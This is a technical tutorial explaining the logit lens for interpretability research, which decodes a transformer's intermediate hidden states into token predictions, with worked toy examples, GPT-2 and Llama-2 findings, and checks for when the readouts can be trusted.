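# Using the logit lens to follow concepts through the layers of a transformer language model

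## How a transformer turns a token into a prediction, layer by layer

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute these probabilities in a series of steps called layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, and the model converts them into probabilities for words only at the end. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, have several ways to make sense of the numbers in between, and the logit lens is among the simplest. It applies the model's final conversion to the numbers from an intermediate layer, which gives a ranked list of words for every layer.

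The logit lens is well known largely because of a finding about models trained mostly on English text. In the middle layers of these models, it often yields an English word even when the question is in French and the answer is in Chinese. Whether this means the models are "thinking in English" depends on what the lists of numbers passed between layers are and what the model's final operation does to them.

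A single prompt from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) is enough to follow the process. The prompt, given to Meta's Llama-2 family of models, lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation. It ends with a fifth French word, "fleur", the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is "花", which means flower.

### Tokens and vectors

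A model works with tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that other models' vocabularies range from about 50,000 to over 250,000. A word may be a single token or a string of several. Because the model predicts one token at a time, its next-token probabilities cover only the first fragment of a multi-token word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism". If only "photo" appears in a list of decoded tokens, a reader can't tell which word it belongs to.

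The share of words that are single tokens in Llama-2 varies widely by language. Wendler and colleagues built their word lists around Chinese words that are single tokens, but only 55% of the French words they used, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens.

The model first looks up each token of the prompt in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every vocabulary entry. Each vector is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. From this point on, the model keeps one vector per position in the text. At the last position of the example, that vector starts out as the embedding of a quotation mark, which contains no information about flowers, French or Chinese. After the last layer, the model has to predict "花" from the vector at that position.

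### What a layer adds

The vector that a model holds for one position after a given layer is the hidden state, written $h^{(l)}$ for layer $l$, with $h^{(0)}$ for the embedding. Each layer computes an update and adds it on:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F_l(h^{(l)})$$

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and two vectors can be added only if they have the same length. Every hidden state from the embedding to the final layer therefore has $d$ entries, so any operation that accepts the last one also accepts the others.

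The update has two parts, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from other positions. Each of its attention heads computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, adds up the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, and passes the sum through learned matrices. Although the formula above shows only the hidden state being updated, $F_l$ takes the hidden states at all positions so far. The feed-forward block uses only the vector at the current position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually maps it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers.

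In the example, the final position can only get information about "fleur", or about the pattern of translating into Chinese, through attention. No attention head can read from later positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the last position the only one with access to the entire prompt, and its output also determines the next token. Most measurements of a concept's language therefore use the hidden state at that position.

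Applying the update rule repeatedly gives the final state of a model with $L$ layers as a plain sum:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + F_0(h^{(0)}) + F_1(h^{(1)}) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h^{(L-1)})$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

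Vectors at different layers have the same shape, but they may not represent information in the same way. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, described a hypothetical model that rotates its vectors by some arbitrary amount at every layer and still performs the same overall computation. The final operation would turn this model's intermediate vectors into gibberish, even though no information had been lost. Researchers have to measure how far each real model keeps to one set of directions from layer to layer.

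A few recent models use several parallel streams instead of one. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies hyper-connections, which expand the hidden state into these streams and mix them with learned matrices. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash use four streams, and DeepSeek's model card for V4 lists the technique. In these models, a layer's state at one position is four vectors, and an analyst has to decide how to merge them before the rest of this account applies.

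### From the last state to a word

Two operations stand between the final hidden state and the scores. The first is normalization, which brings the vector to a standard scale. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Llama-2 uses a simpler one, RMSNorm. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, it skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

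$$\text{norm}(h)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the learned scale. The division discards the overall length of the vector, so only its direction affects what follows. Modern models also normalize the input to each block inside a layer, but they leave the stream itself alone, which is why it remains a simple sum and needs one last normalization at the top.

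The second operation is multiplication by the unembedding matrix, $U$. This matrix has one vector $u_t$ for each vocabulary token $t$, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(h^{(L)})$$

A token scores high when the normalized state points in the direction of its vector in the unembedding matrix. Despite its name, this matrix need not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers and passes each embedding straight to the unembedding. Its best strategy is to predict which token usually comes next, so "Barack" should yield "Obama" and not "Barack". In GPT-2, the OpenAI model in nostalgebraist's post, the raw embeddings do decode to roughly the input token, because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

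Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "花", "flower" and "fleur", with logits 5, 3 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. A token whose logit is two points higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable. The model, or the software that runs it, then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

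### Entropy, rank and KL divergence

With tens of thousands of tokens and dozens of layers, nobody can inspect every probability, so researchers summarize. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one token has all the probability and one when two tokens have half each. It is highest when every token is equally likely, at about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000, which is close to $2^{15}$. The three-token example has an entropy of about 0.6 bits out of a possible 1.6. Entropy does not depend on which tokens are most likely, so a confident wrong prediction has entropy just as low as a confident right one.

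A token's rank is its position when all tokens are sorted from highest logit to lowest. Nostalgebraist used rank to show that, at a middle layer, GPT-2's final prediction was often already near the top of the 50,257 candidates but not yet first. Rank doesn't show how far the top token is ahead of the others, though. The top token could have a probability of 0.9 or be barely ahead in an almost flat distribution, which is a good reason to report entropy along with rank.

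Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions, typically the one from an intermediate layer and the model's actual output:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log_2 \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are equal and grows as $Q$ assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Its value depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. If $P$ is the three-token distribution above and $Q$ assigns each token one third, then $D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$ is about 1.0 bit, while $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel P)$ is about 2.0 bits.

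This asymmetry misled nostalgebraist, who plotted the divergence between GPT-2's final distribution and each layer's distribution. The plots suggested that the input token vanished abruptly after the first layer and that the model then moved smoothly towards its output. A commenter objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so the values do not trace a path through a space. When nostalgebraist measured each layer against the input instead, the jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller.

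### A word from a third language

For the "fleur" prompt, Wendler and colleagues also applied the final operation to Llama-2's intermediate states. The top prediction at the last layer was correctly "花". At some earlier layers it was "flower", although the prompt contains no English word for the plant and the correct answer is in Chinese.

A pivot language is one whose words dominate the predictions read from the middle layers although neither the input nor the output is in that language, as with English here. The term comes from translation, where a translator who doesn't know a language pair directly may go through a third language that has good links to both. The logit lens shows only that, at certain layers, the normalized hidden state has a larger dot product with the vector for "flower" than with the vector for "花". This could happen because the model translates French to English and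 then English to Chinese, as the analogy suggests. It could also happen if the state represents the concept of a flower in no particular language but happens to lie closer to the English token's vector.

### Predicted, present and used

When "flower" tops the list at layer 20, for example, the model would rank "flower" first if it skipped its remaining layers. Its actual output comes from $h^{(20)}$ plus everything the later layers add, and those additions can outweigh or cancel what was already there.

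The hidden state also contains information that doesn't appear when it is decoded into tokens. Each logit is a dot product with a token's vector, so a part of the state at right angles to all the token vectors affects the logits only through the scale set by normalization. Wendler and colleagues illustrate this with an idealized case in which the token vectors fill only a subspace. Decoding would then entirely miss the part of the state perpendicular to that subspace. In the largest Llama-2 model, the token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions, but unevenly. Of the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, 54% account for 80% of the variance. Some directions therefore have little effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the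 stream free for other information. In the "fleur" example, the instruction to answer in Chinese must be available somewhere before "花" can become the top prediction, but it may not appear in the decoded tokens.

Researchers usually test whether hidden states contain some information, such as a word's part of speech, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from those states. A flexible probe can learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the state, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and subtract that score. Even a probe that passes this check shows only a correlation, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, so the model may not rely on the information for its predictions. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

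Information in a hidden state can affect the output in two ways. It can stay in the sum to the end and contribute directly to the logits, or later blocks can use it to compute what they add. Information perpendicular to the token vectors can affect the output essentially only in the second way. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by replacing a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another.

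Probes can recover information that the model doesn't use at that layer, and they can miss information that it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with patching in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. These were image models, so the result shows that the mismatch is possible, but not how common it is in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch using another method. It split hidden states into separate features and ranked them twice, by their alignment with a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Many features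 that were important to the probe had little effect on the output, while a smaller set influenced both.

Interventions can also miss information that the model uses. If researchers erase a piece of information and the output stays the same, the model may still have been using it, because a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues note.

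## Computing a readout at every layer

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It requires no training and only one run of the model. It also requires access to the model's weights and hidden states, which a chat window doesn't provide, so researchers use it on models whose developers have published the weights.

### The procedure

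For the "fleur" prompt in the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 32 layers, the steps are:

1. Choose a position. Here it is the last one, the opening quotation mark, because the model predicts "花" from there.
2. Run the model once on the whole prompt and store the hidden state at that position after every layer, from $h^{(0)}$ to $h^{(32)}$. This gives 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.
3. Apply the model's final normalization to each vector, including the learned scale.
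4. Multiply each result by the unembedding matrix $U$, which gives 32,000 logits per layer.
5. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
6. For each layer, record the top token and its probability, the probability and rank of any token of interest (here "花" and "flower"), and the entropy.

Steps 3 to 5 fit in one line:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(U \, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

The distribution $p^{(l)}$ is the readout for layer $l$. Belrose and colleagues call the sequence of readouts, from the first layer to the last, the prediction trajectory. The readout for the last layer is the model's own output, so if the two differ, there is a mistake in the code.

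The same steps work at any position, because a transformer computes a next-token prediction at every position of the prompt. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to display the results, a grid with layers along one side and positions along the other. Each cell shows the top token and is coloured by one number, such as the probability, rank or entropy. Readouts before the last position need careful interpretation, as an example in the paper shows. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 readout at the token "Tower" has "France" in first place and "Paris" in third, though neither is a likely next word. They look more like associations with the landmark, which may help the model later in the sentence.

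### The full model with its later layers set to zero

Belrose and colleagues derive the lens by splitting the residual stream's running sum at layer $l$. The model's logits are then

$$z = U \, \text{norm}\Big(h^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h^{(k)})\Big)$$

This is still exact. It is the ordinary output, written with layer $l$ as the starting point. Setting every update in the sum to zero leaves

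$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = U \, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})$$

The lens thus gives the output the model would produce if its layers after $l$ added nothing. Researchers call removing the layers' contributions in this way zero ablation.

The logit lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero, which Belrose and colleagues point out is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, training would have shaped the earlier layers to produce states that decode properly only after that vector is added. The lens leaves the vector out, so the final operation receives a kind of input it never had during training. Trained corrections such as the tuned lens replace the zero with a learned term.

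The derivation also assumes that normalization does not change the stream itself. That holds for most current models, but the original transformer design normalizes the stream after every addition, so its final state is not a plain sum. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) faced this problem in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on a transformer of the older type. For each layer's readout, they set all later attention and feed-forward outputs to zero but kept the later normalizations. They then tested whether the readouts were meaningful by using each one to choose moves in a tournament. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,055 after the tenth and 2,268 for the full network.

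The chess network also shows how far the truncated model can differ from the full one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which an intermediate layer's readout was the winning move, but later layers changed it to a worse one in the final output.

### An example small enough to check by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. The hidden state has three entries, and the vocabulary has three tokens with these vectors in the unembedding matrix:

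- "flower": (2, 0, 0)
- "花": (0, 2, 0)
- "the": (0, 0, 0)

All the states below have a length of about $\sqrt{3}$, so their root mean square is 1. With every learned scale also set to 1, RMSNorm leaves them unchanged, and the logits are plain dot products. For the middle state, they are 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 for "flower", 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for "花" and 0 for "the". The exponentials are about 11.0, 2.2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the second row.

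| State | Hidden state | "flower" | "花" | "the" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0.1, 1.73) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.58 |
| Middle | (1.2, 0.4, 1.18) | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Late | (0.4, 1.6, 0.53) | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The top token changes from "flower" to "花" between the middle and late states, as it did for Llama-2. "花" is also the top token in the early state, but that means little because its probability is barely above one third and the entropy is almost at its maximum of 1.585 bits. A table of top tokens alone would suggest that this model started with Chinese, switched to English and then returned to Chinese.

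The early readout is nearly flat, even though the early state is as long as the others, because almost all of the state's length is in the third coordinate. Every token vector has a zero there, so that coordinate doesn't affect the readout. In a real model, such a coordinate might hold information about the flower that no layer has yet turned into a word.

The third coordinate still affects the readout through normalization. Doubling it in the middle state, from 1.18 to 2.36, raises the root mean square to about 1.55 and shrinks all the logits by that factor. The probability of "flower" falls from 0.77 to 0.64, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

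GPT-2 has neurons that work this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2's state to almost nothing. A group of "entropy neurons" writes almost exclusively to those directions. They lengthen the state without directly changing any logit, and the final normalization then scales down the rest of the state. A readout's entropy can therefore change because of a part of the state that doesn't correspond to any word.

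### What goes wrong without normalization

Hidden states in real models differ greatly in length from layer to layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that they grow with depth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the average length in Gemma-2-27B rises from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last.

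If the code skips the division by the root mean square, each logit grows in proportion to the state's length. If the toy model's middle state were ten times as long but pointed in the same direction, the logits would be 24, 8 and 0, and "flower" would have a probability of almost exactly 1. At a tenth of the original length, "flower" would get only 0.38. All logits at a layer change by the same factor, so the mistake distorts the probabilities and entropies but not the token ranks. In a plot of entropy against depth, the model would appear to become more certain simply because its vectors were getting longer.

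Leaving out the learned scale can change the ranking itself, because the scale multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and so changes the direction of the state. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest of these factors is about 82. For models that use LayerNorm, subtracting the mean and adding the learned offset can also affect the ranking.

Software may build the scale into the unembedding matrix without making this obvious. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows, for both kinds of normalization, that this gives the same logits as multiplying the state by the scale and then by the original matrix. TransformerLens, a library for this kind of research, builds the scale in by default, so code that applies it again counts it twice. The emotion study notes that Gemma-2 can also cause errors because it stores each factor as $w$ but multiplies by $1 + w$. The study also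 found that float16, a common 16-bit number format, produced invalid values in Gemma's hidden states at layer 31, so it switched to bfloat16, which can represent much larger numbers.

### The first results, from GPT-2 in 2020

*interpreting GPT*, a post by nostalgebraist, introduced the method, though a commenter later pointed to a paper on Google's BERT model that had used nearly the same technique a few months earlier. The post mainly used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its version of the lens differed slightly from the procedure above because it normalized the states but left out the learned scale and offset.

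Nostalgebraist tested GPT-2 mainly on the abstract of the paper about its successor, GPT-3. The earliest readouts were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Later readouts typically progressed from shallow guesses, which had the right part of speech or style, to better ones, though some positions skipped a stage. The abstract calls GPT-3 "an autoregressive language model". After "an aut", an intermediate readout was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "175", an early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, but the actual text had "billion".

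In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured the shallow guesses on a larger scale, using four models, including the same size of GPT-2. They gave the models passages from English Wikipedia and sorted each layer's top tokens by how common they are. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer but only 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer.

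Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output. When a state contains little information about the next word, the lens can best match that output by favouring common words. Some of the common words in the early-layer readouts could therefore come from the lens. They checked the lens and concluded that the readouts do reflect what the early layers contain.

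#### Where the input token goes

In GPT-2, the input token seemed to disappear from the readouts after the first layer. Nostalgebraist, who had expected the readouts to shift gradually from resembling the input token to resembling the output, took this to mean that the model immediately converts its input into a guess about the output and then refines that guess.

The commenters' objection to KL divergence led to a correction. nostalgebraist measured each layer against the input and also plotted the input token's rank at every layer. The rank often stayed in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257, which is too low to appear in a list of top tokens but much higher than it would be if the layers had erased the token. Rank also depended on context, as three commas in the same passage had very different rank curves.

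Another commenter thought the initial jump was unsurprising. The embedding reflects only one word, so it is bound to predict the next word poorly. The first layer brings in context from the rest of the text, so a large change there is expected. This explains why the output-like guess improves so suddenly, but not how the model can still copy an input token many layers later.

#### Copying "plasma"

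The post also tested copying. The first sentence of the prompt was about how, when people say "plasma", they sometimes mean a state of matter. The second sentence began by repeating the phrase "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. But "plasma" ranked poorly in the readouts at that position until the last few layers, even though the repetition was obvious from the text.

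At the first occurrence of "plasma", the token kept an unusually good rank through the later layers. Nostalgebraist suggested that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but also gave a counterexample in which "G" and "PT", the two pieces of the first "GPT" in the other passage, were not well preserved.

It is also possible that the information needed for copying sits in directions that the lens can't show. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) called the part of the residual stream on which the unembedding matrix has the least effect "dark". It linked this part to attention sinks, which are positions, usually the first token, that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dark part does anything at the other positions.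 They defined it as the weakest 5% of directions, or 205 of 4,096 in the models they studied.

Their test used sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. A model can predict the second half almost perfectly by copying from the first. The researchers swapped the dark part of the hidden states between sequences, across four consecutive layers, and left the first token unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy dropped to almost zero when the swap started at any layer from 4 to 20. As a control, they swapped directions that the unembedding matrix does use, choosing enough of them to harm the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the first swap did. Copying stayed largely intact. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar but smaller difference.

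In a second experiment, Kuleshova and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B questions with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. When they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of each text, the model favored the passage's answer in 22% of cases, down from 88%. Under the control, it did so in 81%. The shuffling barely changed its accuracy on factual questions without a passage.

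To use earlier text, then, these two models depend on information that a readout largely misses. This could explain the "plasma" case, but nobody in this line of work ran the experiment on GPT-2. The exchange also doesn't show what the dark directions contain. They might hold the identity of the token to copy, or only a signal that helps attention heads find it.

### Why intermediate states decode at all

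Nostalgebraist's imaginary model, which rotates its vectors at every layer, shows that nothing guarantees a sensible readout. In the toy example, a quarter turn in the plane of the first and third coordinates takes the middle state from (1.2, 0.4, 1.18) to (−1.18, 0.4, 1.2). If the next layer's weights undo the turn, the model's output stays the same, but the lens now gives "花" a probability of 0.67, "the" 0.30 and "flower" 0.03. A rotation can therefore make the lens return a plausible but wrong word, which is harder to notice than gibberish.

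The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't behave like this. The first is the residual connection, which lets a layer keep a vector unchanged by adding nothing. To rotate the vector, the layer would have to learn an update that cancels the old version and writes the new one. Training doesn't favor a rotation unless it helps, so directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer.

The second reason is weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of a model's weights. Squaring penalises one large change more than many small ones with the same total. As a rough illustration, a single layer that makes a change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten layers that each make a change of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The penalty therefore favours spreading a transformation over many layers, which would make the readouts change smoothly.

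Both arguments identify tendencies but don't establish how strong they are in a particular model. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM, which also have residual connections. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the underlying assumption as being that all layers share the same coordinates, and finds that it breaks down mostly in the earlier layers.

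### Projecting the output of a single component

The residual stream is a sum, so the same projection can be applied to one of its terms. This is useful for finding out which part of the model raised the score of "花". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the technique, direct logit attribution, as an extension of the logit lens to individual attention heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons. If a component adds the vector $c$ to the stream in a model with RMSNorm, its direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

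$$\frac{u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot c)}{\sigma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the complete final state.

In the toy example, suppose the late state is the final one and a single component produced the whole change from the middle state. Its output is then (−0.8, 1.2, −0.65), and since $\sigma$ is 1, it contributes −1.6 to "flower", +2.4 to "花" and 0 to "the". Adding these to the middle logits of 2.4, 0.8 and 0 gives the late logits of 0.8, 3.2 and 0. The component accounts for the whole switch from "flower" to "花", partly by raising the logit of the Chinese word and partly by lowering that of the English one.

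The contributions add up like this only while $\sigma$ is fixed. Removing a component would also change the size of the final state, and therefore the contribution of every other component. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes this point and treats the score of a single head as an approximation.

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) instead normalize each component's output by itself and convert it into a full distribution. They warn that this distribution shows which tokens the update promotes in isolation and is not a next-token prediction. Normalizing separately also discards the update's size. The component in the toy example would give "花" a probability of 0.92, and so would the same update at a hundredth of the size, which would hardly affect the output.

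Such readouts can still be informative. Yang and colleagues recorded the entropy of the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state at every layer, and trained a classifier on these numbers to detect false answers. Including either output's entropy along with the hidden state's improved detection in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Some vectors are better projected without normalization. The emotion study built a vector for each emotion by averaging Gemma's hidden states over stories about that emotion and subtracting the average over all emotions. Direct projection of the "guilty" vector gave "guilt" as the top token. After the final normalization, "guilt" dropped out of the top five, and several other emotions produced mostly word fragments. The study attributes this to difference vectors lacking the baseline variation of a real hidden state, which normally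 limits the effect of the large learned factors. It recommends the normalized lens for real hidden states and direct projection for difference vectors.

All of these methods measure only a component's direct path to the output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that this can produce illusory interpretations. If a feed-forward block matters mainly because a later attention head reads its output, that output has to pass through the head's matrices before the unembedding matrix can show its effect. Projecting it straight onto the vocabulary shows a side effect, which may still look meaningful. Other components matter because they influence which positions a later head attends to. Their outputs might not resemble any relevant word, even if the prediction depends on them.

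## Checking whether the readout can be trusted on a given model

The logit lens returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector of the right length, even a random one, so a recognizable word in the list is weak evidence that the method works on a particular model. An analyst who treats a readout as the model's provisional answer assumes that the intermediate layer and the last layer use the same directions for the same information, that the skipped layers would add nothing on average, and that the concept of interest has its own token. Each of these assumptions fails on some models, and the resulting readouts can still look normal.

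### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

GPT-2 turned out to be an easy case. In a 2021 follow-up to *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and got little useful information from it. The follow-up proposed a repair that keeps the model's last layer in the calculation:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h^{(l)}) = U \, \text{norm}\big(h^{(l)} + F_{L-1}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

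This repair helps if the last layer converts the state into the form that the final normalization expects, but the last layer never received this kind of state in training. Belrose and colleagues found the repair only partly successful. When they applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, on a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the top tokens were not interpretable before layer 21.

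The logit lens also failed on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token at that position instead of a plausible next word. In a study of languages, this failure is harder to notice than gibberish. If the input token is a French word, the top token may be French for many layers simply because it repeats the input, and this could be mistaken for evidence that the model represents the concept in French.

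An analyst can detect the echo by running the model on ordinary text and counting how often each layer's top token matches the input token. The last layer is the baseline, because any repetition there is the model's real output. In the "fleur" prompt, the input token at the position of interest is a quotation mark, so an echo would be obvious.

These models are old and small by 2026 standards, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. But the results do show that a readout that works on GPT-2 or Llama-2 may not work on another model.

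### Drift in the coordinates

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains why layers might not share coordinates. A layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. The directions that represent the same information can therefore change from layer to layer, which is called representational drift.

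The toy vectors from the previous section can illustrate how drift affects a readout. The late state was (0.4, 1.6, 0.53), and the lens gave "花" a probability of 0.88. Suppose an earlier layer stores the same state with the second and third numbers swapped, as (0.4, 0.53, 1.6). A later layer swaps them back, so no information is lost and the output stays the same. At the earlier layer, the lens computes logits of 0.8 for "flower", 1.06 for "花" and 0 for "the". The probability of "花" falls to 0.47, "flower" rises from 0.08 to 0.36, and the entropy rises from 0.62 to 1.47 bits. The model would appear undecided even though its state already contains the answer.

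Entropy doesn't reliably reveal the problem. If the layer swapped the first two numbers instead, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 0.88, and the entropy would be just as low as for the correct readout.

Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in Pythia 12B by comparing covariance matrices. Such a matrix records how much each pair of coordinates varies together across many tokens. For two layers with matrices $A$ and $B$, they computed

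$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 if the matrices are proportional, so the growth of hidden states with depth does not affect it. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates that became prominent at layer 4 varied so much that they dominated the comparison. Without them, similarity declined smoothly as the two layers got further apart. The final layer often differed sharply from the layers before it, which matters because the logit lens decodes every state as if it came from the final layer.

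The two coordinates had to be removed because a coordinate with very large variance can hide changes in the others. Suppose three coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1, 1 and 0 at one layer and 1, 0 and 1 at another. The similarity is 0.5. If the first coordinate instead has a variance of 100 at both layers, the similarity is 0.9999, even though the other two have still exchanged variances.

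Covariance can also change when no direction has changed its meaning. Suppose the variances are again 1, 1 and 0, and a layer writes new information with a variance of 4 into the third coordinate, leaving the others alone. The similarity drops to 0.33, lower than after the exchange. A falling similarity is therefore a warning but doesn't prove that the old directions have stopped working.

A second experiment on the same model provides stronger evidence. Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for each layer (the affine map of a tuned lens) and then applied it unchanged at other layers. Predictions got only slightly worse at neighboring layers. They tended to worsen more when the two layers' hidden states had less similar covariances (the rank correlation between worsening and similarity was −0.78). This suggests that the relationship between hidden state and output changed gradually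 with depth in Pythia 12B. An analyst can check for such a change in a new model by comparing the plain readout with one from a trained lens.

### Outlier dimensions

The coordinates that dominated the covariance in Pythia 12B are outlier dimensions, which vary far more than the rest. They also distort readouts through normalization. For example, raising the third coordinate of the toy model's middle state from 1.18 to 10 would cut the probability of "flower" from 0.77 to 0.41.

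Outlier coordinates are unevenly distributed across layers, so an entropy curve can jump at the layer where one appears. A jump at the same layer on every prompt is a reason to suspect them. To check, the analyst computes each coordinate's variance over a few thousand tokens, sets the coordinates with extreme variance to their average values, and recomputes the readout. If the target token's rank changes substantially, the original readout depended on the outliers. This change belongs only in the lens calculation because, as Belrose and colleagues point out, removing an outlier direction from the running model can severely damage its performance.

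In theory, no single coordinate of the residual stream should be special. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* examines why some are outliers in practice and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates for each dimension separately. It rules out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. If this explanation is right, outliers depend on a model's training, and its architecture alone is not enough to predict them.

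### Skipped updates that do not average to zero

If the later layers' combined addition to the residual stream is far from zero on average, every readout omits that average, so the same tokens score too high or too low on every prompt.

In the toy model, adding the vector (−0.8, 1.2, −0.65) to the middle state produced the late state and changed the readout from "flower" to "花". Section 2 treated this vector as a component's response to the prompt. If the later layers instead added the same vector on every text, the lens would read "flower" from the middle state only because it left out this constant. With the constant included, the middle state would already decode to "花" with a probability of 0.88.

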